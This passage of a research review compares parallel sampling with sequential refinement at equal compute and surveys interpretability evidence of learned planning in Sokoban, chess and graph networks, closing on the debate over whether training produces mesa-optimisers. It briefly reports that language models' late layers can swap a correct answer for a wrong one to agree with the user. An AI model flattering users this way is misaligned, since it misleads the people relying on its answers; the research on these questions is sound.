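Another of their theorems relies on a standard conjecture in complexity theory instead of the query model. It shows that if the chains' length stays fixed as the graph grows, a majority vote over any polynomial number of them stays close to 50% accuracy, because the whole procedure, including the vote, is still in TC0. A single chain of polynomial length, however, can solve the problem.

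Mirtaheri and colleagues' experiments fit the query model well, though they have no proof that transformers search in the way it assumes. They trained small four-layer transformers on bridge graphs with up to five stages and added dead ends. A model that learned to write out a whole depth-first search, including wrong turns, always found a valid path, while a model that learned to write only the shortest path never did on the five-stage graph. Across depths, the second model's success rate matched that of choosing at random at every junction, which is 1 in 768 for five stages. Best-of-N raised its accuracy only as fast as this rate predicts. For the same total number of tokens, one longer search always beat several shorter ones.

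They also tested three open models with 32 billion weights on a two-stage graph. With chains shorter than about 1,000 tokens, the models did little better than guessing, no matter how many samples voted on the answer. The models used many of those tokens to describe their approach before starting on it. Once the chains were long enough, adding samples became a better use of tokens than making the chains longer.

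### Two studies of refinement that disagree

*The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) compared refinement, in which each attempt builds on the ones before, with independent attempts. Five open models made three, six or nine attempts at each question. The questions came from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems a year, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Refinement did better in 43 of the 45 comparisons, tied in one and lost in one. The table shows the results for six attempts.

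| Model | AIME 2025, refinement | AIME 2025, parallel | GPQA, refinement | GPQA, parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 60.0% | 46.7% | 60.6% | 57.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.0% | 53.3% | 72.7% | 71.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 66.7% | 30.0% | 65.7% | 63.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 76.7% | 30.0% | 80.3% | 68.2% |
| Kimi-K2 | 63.3% | 43.3% | 74.8% | 73.7% |

The largest gap, for Qwen3-235B on AIME 2025, is 23 questions against 9. That is too large to be luck, but the token limit probably explains much of it. Sharma and Chopra allowed each attempt at most 4,096 tokens, while Replicate's *qwen3-235b-a22b-instruct-2507* page recommends 16,384 for most questions. According to ActuIA's *Alibaba launches Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 and breaks away from hybrid reasoning*, the model scores 70.3 on AIME 2025. Voting over six capped attempts scored less than half that.

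An independent attempt that runs out of tokens probably gives a poor answer or none, whereas a refining model can read its unfinished work and continue. The study therefore seems to compare one chain that is long enough with six that are too short, the case in which Mirtaheri and colleagues' theorems favour the long chain. On GPQA, the gap is only one to three points for four of the five models, perhaps because those questions need less working.

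Some of the other gaps are also uncertain. Each AIME question is worth 3.3 points, so several of the differences amount to one or two questions. For GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2024 with six attempts, the paper reports 66.7% for refinement in one table and at most 56.7% in another. Parallel sampling also scored 56.7%.

Gu and colleagues found instead that parallel sampling did better on both AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. They compared up to eight solutions per question, using Gemini 2.5 Flash and several open models.

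| | Sharma and Chopra | Gu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they kept equal | Tokens allowed for output | Number of solutions |
| Limit on one attempt | 4,096 tokens | 32,000 tokens of context for open models, no thinking limit for Gemini |
| What a later attempt can see | The earlier attempts | The last solution, or all of them |
| Ahead | Refinement | Parallel sampling |

When Gemini 2.5 Flash could see all its earlier solutions to a programming problem, its average thinking fell below 2,000 tokens, so eight solutions refined in sequence used less compute than eight independent ones. Comparing equal numbers of solutions therefore favoured parallel sampling more than a comparison at equal tokens would have. But the model wasn't told to think less, and it had as much room to think as before.

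### Why refinement did worse

Gu and colleagues tested three explanations for parallel sampling's advantage. One was that parallel sampling benefits from voting, whereas refinement normally returns its last answer, so they applied the same selection methods to both. On mathematics, voting over the sequential answers did not improve results. On programming, selecting the best sequential solution helped somewhat, because some models had found a correct solution and then broken it. But the gap remained, and with a perfect selector it stayed the same or grew.

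Longer prompts don't seem to explain why refinement lost. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 62.2% of programming problems without extra code and 63.2% with 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code in front of each one, the largest amount tested. Refinement also lost when the model saw only its last solution, which barely lengthened the prompt.

The evidence supported only one explanation, that sequential sampling reduces exploration. For every model they tested, sequential solutions were more alike than independent ones. On an AIME problem whose answer is 735, Qwen3-14B answered 147, then repeated that answer with nearly the same argument on its next attempt. They found attention heads in that model that copied from matching places in the earlier solutions, whether those solutions were right or wrong.

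In another test, Gemini 2.5 Flash generated several samples from a prompt that included some of its earlier solutions. Including more solutions helped when only one sample was drawn, but a prompt containing only the question did better with several. The earlier solutions improved the average attempt but made the attempts too similar for extra ones to add much.

Better feedback reduced the problem. When the models saw which of the hidden tests their programs had failed, refinement caught up with parallel sampling for Gemini 2.5 Flash and a 14-billion-weight model, though not for a 7-billion-weight one. A real user wouldn't have those tests, so this result shows what refinement could do with excellent feedback.

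### How the task and the model change the result

In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) compared sequential and parallel search at equal compute on two puzzles, CountDown and hard Sudoku. In CountDown, the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, and there are 1,152 possible paths. The Sudoku grids had only about 20 of their 81 cells filled in.

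Two small models were trained for each of two puzzles, CountDown and Sudoku. One learned from records of a depth-first search, including its mistakes, and searched in a single long chain. The other learned only from correct solutions and made many independent attempts. Solutions to both puzzles are easy to check, so the second model could use best-of-N with a perfect scorer. Independent attempts did better on CountDown at every compute budget, but the searching model did better on Sudoku.

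The depth of the puzzle explains part of this. A CountDown solution takes only three operations, so even a model that gets each one right half the time succeeds in one attempt out of eight. In a Sudoku with 60 empty cells, a model that fills each cell correctly 90% of the time finishes only about one attempt in 560 without a mistake. A model that can go back and correct cells can still solve the puzzle after making a mistake.

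The searching model's training also limited its performance on CountDown. It learned from a depth-first search that solved only 57% of the puzzles, and it copied that search's inefficient order. Making it larger didn't help, whereas the model trained on solutions found better strategies of its own and improved with size. The searching model also wrote out steps it could have computed without writing them down. When Qin and colleagues removed one step from each search record, it did about as well as the model trained on solutions.

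After reinforcement learning, according to Qin and colleagues' summary, the searching CountDown model solved nearly 70% of puzzles at the largest budget, well above the search it had learned from. The other model became much better at solving a puzzle in one attempt, succeeding about 42% of the time, but its attempts became so similar that drawing more of them helped little. Which method does better therefore depends partly on training.

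A model's natural chain can also be long enough already. Some researchers lengthen chains by adding the word "Wait" when the model would otherwise stop. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) tested this on three mathematics benchmarks and reports that accuracy can fall as the chain gets longer. With a budget of 16,000 tokens, parallel chains gave around 22% more accuracy than adding "Wait", and around 47% more than forcing the chain to an exact length. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) found that six reasoning models often kept reasoning well past the point where their measured accuracy peaked, and that most of the later steps made no measurable difference. However, a user can't know in advance where that peak will be.

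*The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) compared short and long chains from eight open models and found no method that was best for all of them. On hard problems, DeepSeek-R1 was right in 61% of its short chains and 48% of its long ones, while Qwen3-32B was right in 22% of its short chains and 45% of its long ones. The study didn't set the length of each chain, so a long chain may be a sign that the model was struggling, and the figures don't show how accuracy would change if a model were made to think for longer.

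### Comparisons from late 2026

Refinement still tends to get stuck with newer models. In *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling*, Rance, Pizzati and colleagues (2026) tested three sequential methods with three models on mathematics and game problems. They looked for attractors, groups of similar answers that a run rarely leaves once it enters. On average, 53.8% of runs entered an attractor within the first four rounds. This is harmless when the answers are correct, but some runs got stuck on wrong answers to questions that the same model answered correctly in other runs.

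They then chose one of the three models at random for each step. An answer that traps one model may not trap another. Switching models made early trapping about 21 percentage points less common. With the same number of attempts, the share of problems for which the mixed sequence found a correct answer was 3.3 percentage points higher than for independent samples from the same mixture.

Finding a correct answer at some point is easier than returning it at the end. Simple mixing lowered final accuracy because the models also abandoned correct answers. An adjusted schedule that balanced mixing against using only the strongest model raised final accuracy by just over two points on two of the benchmarks.

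Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, measured budgets in dollars as well as tokens. They gave inexpensive reasoning models two or four times the token allowance of a single answer and counted every call toward the budget, including calls that chose among answers. The table gives the average change from a single answer, in percentage points. Five models ran the parallel methods on most tasks, but only two had a long enough context window to run the revision method.

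| Task | Parallel, up to 2× | Parallel, up to 4× | Revision, up to 4× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +0.7 | +4.0 | +0.8 |
| Programming | +6.2 | −8.6 | −0.5 |
| Tasks in phone-style apps | −4.2 | −4.6 | −7.2 |
| Tasks in a computer terminal | 0.0 | 0.0 | −5.0 |

The 8.6-point drop on programming came from choosing among the answers. With the fourfold budget, the model wrote three programs and then judged them, but it often failed to return a choice. Submitting the first available program in those cases turned the drop into a gain of 3.6 points. Running the programs on each problem's example tests instead of using a judge gave a gain of 6.8 points.

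Revision looks weak in the table partly because it cost less. On mathematics, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 48 of 60 problems with revision, at 9.6 cents per problem, and 47 with two parallel answers, at 9.8 cents. It solved 52 with the larger parallel budget, but at 17.6 cents. Two differing answers can't produce a majority, so this comparison is weak evidence about which method is better for the same money. In the app tasks, the model's actions changed the environment and it couldn't start again. The parallel methods there compared only plans, and regular self-review reduced Flash's successes from 78 of 160 tasks to 55.

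Yang and colleagues allowed up to 131,072 tokens for a single answer in mathematics or programming, and Gu and colleagues also gave their models ample tokens for reasoning. In both studies, parallel sampling does well once each chain has enough tokens to finish. This agrees with Mirtaheri and colleagues' finding that samples become useful once the chains are long enough.

Parallel agents can do better when they share notes within small teams than when they all share notes or work alone. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, gave 100 agents 12 hours each on tasks such as speeding up programs for graphics processors and writing formal proofs. The agents worked alone, in ten separate teams of ten, or as one team of 100. Teammates could read each other's notes. An automatic scorer then picked the best result. Ten teams of ten beat 100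 agents working alone on 10 of 12 tasks, and beat the single large team on all four tasks where it was tried.

A formula helps to explain this. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of *N* independent scores averages

μ + σ · *a*(*N*),

where *a*(*N*) is about 1.54 for *N* = 10 and 2.51 for *N* = 100. On a task about classifying the points of a graph, single agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, so the formula predicts about 82 for the best of 100. Teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5, which predicts about 92 for the best of ten. Shared notes raised the average, and keeping the teams separate preserved enough variety for selection to be useful. The single large team had a higher average than one agent, but the scorer had only one result to choose from. The formula picked the right winner between teams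 and separate agents on 9 of the 12 tasks.

On the same task, running agents for longer helped less than running more of them. Doubling an agent's time from 6 to 12 hours raised its average score from 52.0 to 52.7. Wang and colleagues calculate that the gain would have had to exceed about 3.4 points to beat doubling the number of agents.

### Costs that token counts hide

Attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so a chain of 32,000 tokens requires about 512 million comparisons, while eight chains of 4,000 require about 64 million in total. The gap in total arithmetic is smaller because attention is only part of the computation. For a model with 32 billion weights, 64 layers and vectors of 5,120 numbers, the long chain takes about 28% more arithmetic than the eight short ones combined. If every chain is ten times longer, the single chain takes about three times as much arithmetic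 as the other eight combined.

A model that refines its answer, like an agent in a long session, also has to process its earlier work again. If each of six attempts uses 4,096 tokens and the prompt includes all the earlier attempts, this adds about 61,000 input tokens in total, which a budget that counts only output leaves out. Providers can store the processed text instead of reprocessing it each time, which reduces the extra computation but doesn't eliminate it.

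Short parallel answers also make better use of hardware. To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory. A model with 32 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 64 gigabytes, which a chip with a memory bandwidth of 3.2 terabytes per second reads in 20 milliseconds. Each read produces one token for a single chain, or eight tokens for eight chains running together. Generating 32,000 tokens therefore takes almost 11 minutes in one chain and about 80 seconds when split evenly across eight.

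A company with many users can keep its chips busy during a long chain by filling the batch with other people's requests. But the user still waits longer, and the chain's stored history takes up memory that could serve other requests. Agarwal and colleagues therefore count both the total tokens (the work) and the tokens that must be generated one after another (the serial depth).

Parallel sampling also requires choosing among the answers, which adds a cost that is easy to overlook. In Yang and colleagues' programming tasks, replacing the judge with the example tests cut the cost by 12% to 49%, depending on the model. Majority voting adds almost no cost, but it works only when answers can match exactly.

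### The assumption that fails

The dominance argument assumes that the searcher can ignore earlier results. A language model can't do this when an earlier answer is in its prompt, because that answer changes the probability of everything the model writes next. Its second attempt is therefore not an independent sample.

Suppose a model solves a problem in 20% of fresh attempts. Eight independent attempts include a correct one 83% of the time. Now suppose that after a wrong answer the model repeats it 80% of the time and makes a fresh attempt otherwise. Each later attempt then succeeds only 4% of the time, and eight attempts in sequence include a correct one only 40% of the time. Feedback would have to make the fresh attempts much more likely to succeed to make up for the repeated ones.

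The argument also assumes that both methods use equal computing resources, which may not hold with long contexts or idle chips. But a difference in resources can't explain Gu and colleagues' result, because they counted solutions and the sequential ones used fewer resources.

A program that controls the model can restore the missing option by leaving earlier answers out of the prompt. *Wider or Deeper?* (Misaki, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) describes such a program, AB-MCTS, which adapts Monte Carlo tree search. It keeps a tree of answers and decides at each point whether to go wider, by asking for a new answer, or deeper, by refining one it already has.

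The program keeps an estimate of the score each option is likely to produce and how uncertain that estimate is. It draws one random score from each estimate and takes the option with the highest. If one answer has scored 0.8 and the rest about 0.2, the program will usually refine the good one. It will sometimes try a new answer instead, because a new answer's score is uncertain and its random draw is sometimes high.

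On competitive programming problems with GPT-4o, AB-MCTS beat independent sampling at most budgets up to 128 calls. With DeepSeek-V3, the two methods were about equal up to 64 calls, and AB-MCTS did better beyond that. It also mostly did better in three machine-learning competitions, though one of its two versions finished slightly behind independent sampling in one. Misaki and colleagues counted calls rather than tokens, so, as with evolved programs, the advantage for the same money is probably smaller.

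## Search found inside trained networks

To find out what algorithm a neural network has learned, researchers study its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. One tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict something from the activations, such as which way a player will push a box several moves later. Another is an intervention, which changes some activations to see whether the output changes as expected.

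A probe's success doesn't prove that a network represents or uses the feature being probed. *Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) discusses a probe that predicts king safety from the activations of a chess network. King safety tends to correlate with the number of pieces on the board, so the probe may have detected that number instead. Even if the network represents king safety, it may not use it. An intervention can test whether it does, although changing one feature often disturbs others. A probe's failure to find a feature is also weak evidence that the feature is absent, because the network may store the information in a form that the probe can't read.

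A network can also plan without searching, for example by recognising a familiar position and recalling the right moves. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) defines a plan as a sequence of future actions, and search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the best.

### A network that plays Sokoban

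The best-studied example is a network that plays Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle that was so hard for parallel A*. The player can push a box but not pull it, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained the network on levels with four boxes and four targets. The training was model-free, so the network had no game simulator and no built-in planning algorithm.

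The network keeps a set of numbers for every square of the board. Each layer updates these numbers from those of neighbouring squares, using the same weights across the whole board. Before each move, the network runs its three layers three times, making nine serial layers, and it carries its memory over to the next move. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99% of new levels, compared with 96% for the next best design.

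Guez and colleagues argued that this network plans, based on its behaviour rather than its activations. For example, they made the player stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, which gave the network more time before its first move. It then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels, while a simpler recurrent network gained nothing from the same delay.

Taufeeque and colleagues trained the same design again and found a similar gain of 4.7% from six extra steps. On levels the network solved only with the extra steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early without them. The extra steps therefore seem to prevent premature pushes that make a level unsolvable.

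The player also wastes time when nobody makes it wait. It sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step incurs a small penalty. Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that training had favoured this pacing because it gives the network time to plan. Several experiments support them:

- Most circles began within the first five steps of a level. Making the player stand still for six steps at the start eliminated about 75% of the early ones.
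- When the researchers replaced a circle with the same number of steps standing still, the player went on to make the same moves for at least 30 steps on at least 60% of levels.
- A probe's predictions of later pushes improved by 0.96 percentage points per step during circles, compared with 0.60 points during other steps at the same stage of a level.
- Networks trained with the option of standing still, at a lower penalty than moving, used it in place of much of the pacing.

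Some circles may still be accidental, but in many cases the extra serial computation evidently raised the network's score by more than the penalty for the wasted steps.

### Reading and editing the plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained two probes on a similar network. For each square, one predicts the direction from which the player will next step onto it, and the other predicts the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Either can also predict "never". The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually form connected routes, including routes from boxes to targets. Probes that received only the board did far worse, so the first two weren't simply computing the routes from the board.

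To test whether the network uses these arrows, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The routes were for the player in half of the levels and for a box in the other half. Without intervention, the network takes the short route. They edited its activations to represent "never" along the short route and an arrow at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the network then solved the level by the long route. The controls are edits of similar size in random directions.

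| Layer edited | Player's path | Control | Box's path | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

These were simple, handmade levels. On hard levels from the standard set, Taufeeque and colleagues could still change the direction of a box in 49% of cases. In many of the failed cases, the new direction would have got the box stuck. When they counted an edit as successful if any of the three other directions worked, the figure rose to 82.5%. Their box probe also predicted at least 90% of pushes 50 steps before they happened.

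A probe could predict the player's own direction fairly well, but editing the network's representation of that direction changed the player's move in only 7% of cases, partly because the representation matters only when the player isn't pushing a box. Still, the probe result alone would have greatly overstated how much the network relies on this information.

### How a plan grows

Bush and colleagues inspected examples by eye and noticed that the arrows seemed to spread from the boxes and the targets at the same time, like a search from both ends. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, checked this idea against the network's weights and found a mechanism for it.

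The network stores separate values on each square for pushes up, down, left and right. A high value for "right" means that if a box is on that square, the player will push it right. The plan then develops in four ways:

1. The first layers mark squares next to boxes, targets and the player.
2. The recurrent weights extend these marks into routes, a few squares at a time. Some weights extend routes forwards from boxes and others backwards from targets. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so a route turns mainly when it can't continue.
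3. Obstacles produce negative values. The same weights carry these back along the route and erase it, which lets an alternative emerge.
4. If two directions compete on a square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger is left.

In one level with two equally good routes for a box, both were visible in the first round of computation. One was slightly stronger and suppressed the other within two moves. When the researchers cut the connections through which the two directions compete, both routes stayed active. So the network extends several routes at once and prunes them as they grow, rather than searching depth-first.

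Other experiments support this account. Of the network's 96 sets of values, 59 appeared to hold the plan. Clearing their memory of the previous step cut the share of levels solved by 58%, while doing the same to the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. Making the extension weights 1.4 times larger let the network solve a level on a 40×40 board, although it had trained only on 10×10 boards. The main mechanisms also appeared in four other networks trained from different random starts.

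In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search. They hadn't found several plans at once or a score for each plan, and the network didn't need more time on levels where A* expands more nodes. The later work did find competing routes, but the network chooses between them square by square, without scoring each complete plan. It doesn't seem to measure the length of a route. It usually chooses short routes because they are the first to connect a box to a target.

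Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) call the network a mesa-optimiser. It is clearly a learned planner, but Hubinger and colleagues' definition also requires an explicitly represented objective that the system uses to score its options. The closest match in this network is the positive value that starts at each target and spreads along the routes leading to it. Whether this value counts as an explicit objective is partly a matter of definition. It differs from the training reward, which includes a penalty for every step, but the difference is harmless because the network tends to choose short routes anyway.

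### Look-ahead in a chess network

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero normally combines Monte Carlo tree search with a neural network. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the tree search in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. The network has 15 layers and 109 million weights, chooses a move in one forward pass, and has separate activations for each of the 64 squares.

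In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a black pawn takes it, and a white rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network chooses the sacrifice by looking ahead, its activations for h4 should matter even though nothing moves there until the third move. The researchers tested this on 22,500 puzzles by replacing the activations for one square at a time with those from a slightly altered version of the position. In layer 10, doing this to the square where the third move lands reduced the odds of the correct first move by enough to lower a 50% probability to 13%. Apart from the square where the first move lands and the square that was altered in the position, the most influential square would have lowered it only to about 37%.

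The network also has a connection that carries this information back to the first move. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that pass information between positions, which in this network are squares. A head in layer 12 often links the square where the third move lands to the square where the first move lands. In more than 10% of puzzles, cutting that single link lowered the probability of the correct move from 50% to 18% or less. Cutting the head's other 4,095 links together had much less effect.

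A probe on Leela's network predicted the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network. The choice of puzzles made this result more likely, because Jenner and colleagues kept only those that Leela solved and a weaker network did not.

Pattern matching could explain some of this. A strong player may recognise the knight sacrifice and the rook checkmate as one familiar pattern, without calculating, and a network may store them together too. One experiment makes that explanation less likely. Leela has heads that link squares a knight's move apart, and others that do the same for bishops and rooks. If the third move was by a rook, for example, the researchers stopped the rook heads from passing on information from its landing square. In 60% of puzzles, this reduced the odds of the correct first move at least as much as a drop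 from 50% to 18% would. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. So the network seems to work out what a piece could do from a square it hasn't reached yet.

### Several lines at once

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) tested whether Leela compares different lines of play, which Jenner and colleagues had not done. It used 609 puzzles in which the network gave two first moves about equal probability. Disrupting the third move of one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other. The head in layer 12 also seemed to carry information back along each line separately. Both results suggest that the network processes the two lines at the same time.

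Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* by breaking the network's layers into simpler parts. They report that the network reasons about moves in parallel. This fits the design of its output stage, which scores all moves at once, each from only the final activations for the square the piece leaves and the square it reaches.

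Cruz also traced the network's look-ahead further. The fifth move affected the network's choice in most types of puzzle, while the seventh was only faintly detectable and seems to be near the limit. Attention heads responded to similar patterns of squares whether these occurred early or late in a line of play, which suggests that the network uses a general method.

Even so, Cruz couldn't rule out sophisticated pattern matching. Some heads mattered mainly in lines that end in checkmate and others mainly in lines that don't, which looks more like a collection of special tricks than a single search procedure. And when the opponent's reply landed on a square that no other move in the line used, disrupting that square had little direct effect. This is odd if the network is searching, because the value of a line in chess depends on the opponent's best reply. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the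 replies in these puzzles may be too obvious to matter.

### When the network ignores its own look-ahead

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) shows that Leela can find the right move and then play another. Sandmann and colleagues fed the activations after each layer into the network's output stage to see which move they would produce. In thousands of puzzles, an intermediate layer produced the correct move but the final output was wrong. Nearly half of these "forgotten" puzzles ended in checkmate.

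The look-ahead still worked in these positions. A probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solved, and the head in layer 12 still carried information back to the first move. But the later layers increasingly favoured safe moves. In 87% of the forgotten puzzles the correct line involved a sacrifice, and in 68% the network chose a quiet move instead.

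Sandmann and colleagues then edited the activations after layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 it had previously missed but failed on 129 it had solved.

The training objective doesn't explain the mistakes. Leela's network learns to match the results of a tree search, and that search gave the correct move 93% of its visits on average when the researchers ran it on the forgotten puzzles. The preference for safety is probably a good rule in most games, and training made it strong enough to override the look-ahead in unusual positions. Sandmann and colleagues cite similar findings in language models, where late layers can replace a correct answer with a wrong one after misleading examples or to agree with the user. So finding a planner inside a network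 isn't enough to predict what the network will do.

### Transformers trained to search graphs

A chess network's algorithm is hard to identify because there is no agreed list of the steps it should take. Graph problems are simpler. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) trained transformers to find routes through graphs, which are sets of points joined by links. On nearly all the examples, the trained models used the same method. For each point, the model stores the set of points it can reach from there. Each layer merges these sets, so the distance they cover can grow exponentially with the number of layers.

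Suppose 1,000 points form a single line. At first, each point's set contains only its immediate neighbour. If point 1 can reach point 2, and point 2 can reach point 3, the model can add point 3 to the set for point 1. Each merge doubles the distance a set covers, as with combining shuffles in pairs. Ten merges therefore cover the whole line, while a search that follows one link at a time needs 999 steps.

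Merging takes far more work than the step-by-step search. Ten layers that each compare every pair of 1,000 points make 10 million comparisons, while the step-by-step search follows only 999 links. But a transformer does most of this work anyway, because attention compares every pair of positions in each layer.

The models still did badly on larger graphs, and neither making them bigger nor letting them write out intermediate steps solved the problem. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) shows how unsuitable training examples can cause failures of this kind. It proves that a simplified transformer with *L* layers can do a simpler task, deciding whether two points are connected, if no two connected points are more than 3^*L* links apart. With three layers, the limit is 27 links.

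The model learns the general method if most training graphs are within the limit, but if most exceed it, the model learns a rule of thumb based on how many links each point has. Ye and colleagues found that keeping the training graphs within the limit made both simplified and standard transformers learn the exact algorithm. So a network may fail to search because its training problems were too hard for its depth, even though it could have learned to search easier ones.

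*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) includes a proof based on the same kind of merging. The network finds a path of up to 2*r* links by joining two parts it has already recorded, each at most *r* links long. All these transformers were trained only on graph problems, though, and *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* notes that its models may use other methods alongside merging.

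### Hidden reasoning and planned rhymes

A model that reasons in hidden vectors could in principle keep several options open, because one vector can represent a mixture of possible next steps. The 2024 paper on COCONUT, an early latent reasoning model, reported that the model's vectors do this and compared the process to breadth-first search, which advances along all branches together. Part of the evidence was that the model, when made to switch back to text partway through its reasoning, gave substantial probability to several different next steps.

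But an ordinary language model also spreads its probability over several words before it outputs one. That may reflect only uncertainty about the next word, and doesn't show that the model has computed what would follow each option. A stronger test would be to disrupt one branch inside the vector and see whether the model switches to another, as Cruz did with Leela.

*Parallel Test-Time Scaling for Latent Reasoning Models* (You, Li and colleagues, 2025) added random noise to models of this kind so they would produce different chains of hidden reasoning. For one model with a billion weights, a single chain solved 44.5% of a set of school mathematics problems, while at least one of 16 noisy chains solved 64.9%. If one chain already explored every promising branch, separate chains shouldn't add so much. But the noise may just have corrected some random slips, and 16 chains raised a larger model's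 score only from 37.5% to 39.7%.

There is clearer evidence that language models can plan a few words ahead. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. In one example, the first line ended with "grab it". Before the model began the second line, its activations already represented "rabbit" and "habit" as possible endings. It normally wrote a line ending in "rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed that word, it wrote one ending in "habit".

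The evidence for planning here comes from intervention as well as probing, since changing the planned word changed the whole line. The example also suggests that the model considered two endings at once. But finding words that rhyme may require only memory, so the example is weak evidence of search. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) point out that explanations of this kind hold only for the prompt under study, whereas their account of the Sokoban network comes from its weights and applies to any level. They consider it unresolved whether modern AI agents internally optimise for a goal.

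### Broad layers and few rounds

Where researchers can identify the algorithm, these networks explore many possibilities in parallel. The Sokoban network extends routes all over the board, and the graph transformers merge the sets for every point at the same time. Leela's layers seem to process at least two lines of play at once.

The way a network uses hardware helps explain this. Each layer has a fixed width, and, as with the rented ovens, its cost is the same whether a calculation inside it is useful or not. What a forward pass lacks is rounds, so a method that wastes evaluations but finishes in fewer layers has an advantage. For a route of 64 links, the numbers of rounds are roughly:

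| Method | Rounds |
|---|---|
| Extend by one link from the start | 64 |
| Extend by one link from both ends | 32 |
| Double the distance covered each round | 6 |

The Sokoban network searches from both ends, but its layers mostly pass information between nearby squares, so it can't easily use the third method. A transformer can, because attention links every position to every other.

This weakens one step in the argument that the sequential advantage leads to learned planners. Sequential search saves evaluations, but extra evaluations inside a layer take almost no extra compute until they exceed its width. Training therefore puts little pressure on a network to try one candidate at a time. It can still favour search that takes many rounds, and the pacing in Sokoban shows that extra rounds can be worth the penalty a network incurs to get them.

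Parallel exploration also has limits. Four boxes can occupy the 64 playable squares of an empty Sokoban board in 635,376 ways, and the network has far too few activations to represent each arrangement separately. It stores arrows on squares instead, so all its possible routes share one board. That works well when the routes are largely independent. When pushing one box changes what is possible for the others, a shared map can't fully represent the alternatives, and a network would need either more rounds to consider them one at a time or a good rule for choosing without considering each one.

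## Whether training prefers searching to stored answers

A network that could implement a search may still do better without one. To play chess, for example, it could store thousands of rules of thumb in its weights, or a method for comparing future positions. Researchers disagree about how often training produces a search.

### The compression argument

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) give the best-known reason to expect search. They argue that training tends to find simple solutions, and that a short search program can replace a long list of responses. Their example is a network trained on a single long maze. If the maze has 10,000 junctions with two exits each, a list of the right turns takes 10,000 bits, or 1,250 bytes. A program that finds a path through any maze can be shorter than that, and its length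 doesn't grow with the maze. Training that favors short programs might therefore produce a general maze solver even from a single maze.

The same reasoning applies to chess and Go, where one strategy, tree search guided by heuristics, works in a vast number of positions. It doesn't apply to a network that has to learn random labels, because no short rule produces them.

Hubinger and colleagues also argue that variety favours search. In their toy model, training supplies *P* bits of optimisation, where each bit halves the space of possibilities, and *N* different situations each need their own policy. Giving the network the ability to do *x* bits of search in every situation uses up *f*(*x*) of the training bits. Each situation then gets

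(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*

bits in total. Suppose *P* is 1,000 and each bit of search takes 50 bits of training. With 10 situations, stored answers give 100 bits per situation and search gives only 20. With 1,000 situations, stored answers give 1 bit and search still gives 20. The balance tips at 50 situations.

The model's result depends largely on two assumptions. One is that a stored rule never helps in more than one situation. The other is that search can use computation up to some limit without penalty, so the model counts only the training needed to learn to search. Hubinger and colleagues call the model a sketch, and they expected a penalty on running time to count against search.

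### Search has to pay for itself

Ivan Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, objects that the compression argument uses the wrong measure of simplicity. That measure counts the length of a program and ignores how long the program takes to run. Bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it is in order, is probably about the shortest sorting program, but it needs 3.6 million shuffles on average to sort ten items.

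Gradient descent works within fixed limits on compute and memory. Vendrov imagines a network that can take no more than 50 steps in sequence. Each step can use up to 100 million multiply-adds, and the network has 100 kilobytes in which to keep intermediate results. Training adjusts the weights to give the best approximate answers within those limits. Compute or memory used for search can't be used to improve a direct policy, and Vendrov doubts that gradient descent favours short programs strongly enough to outweigh that disadvantage. Training may instead produce a loose collection of heuristics.

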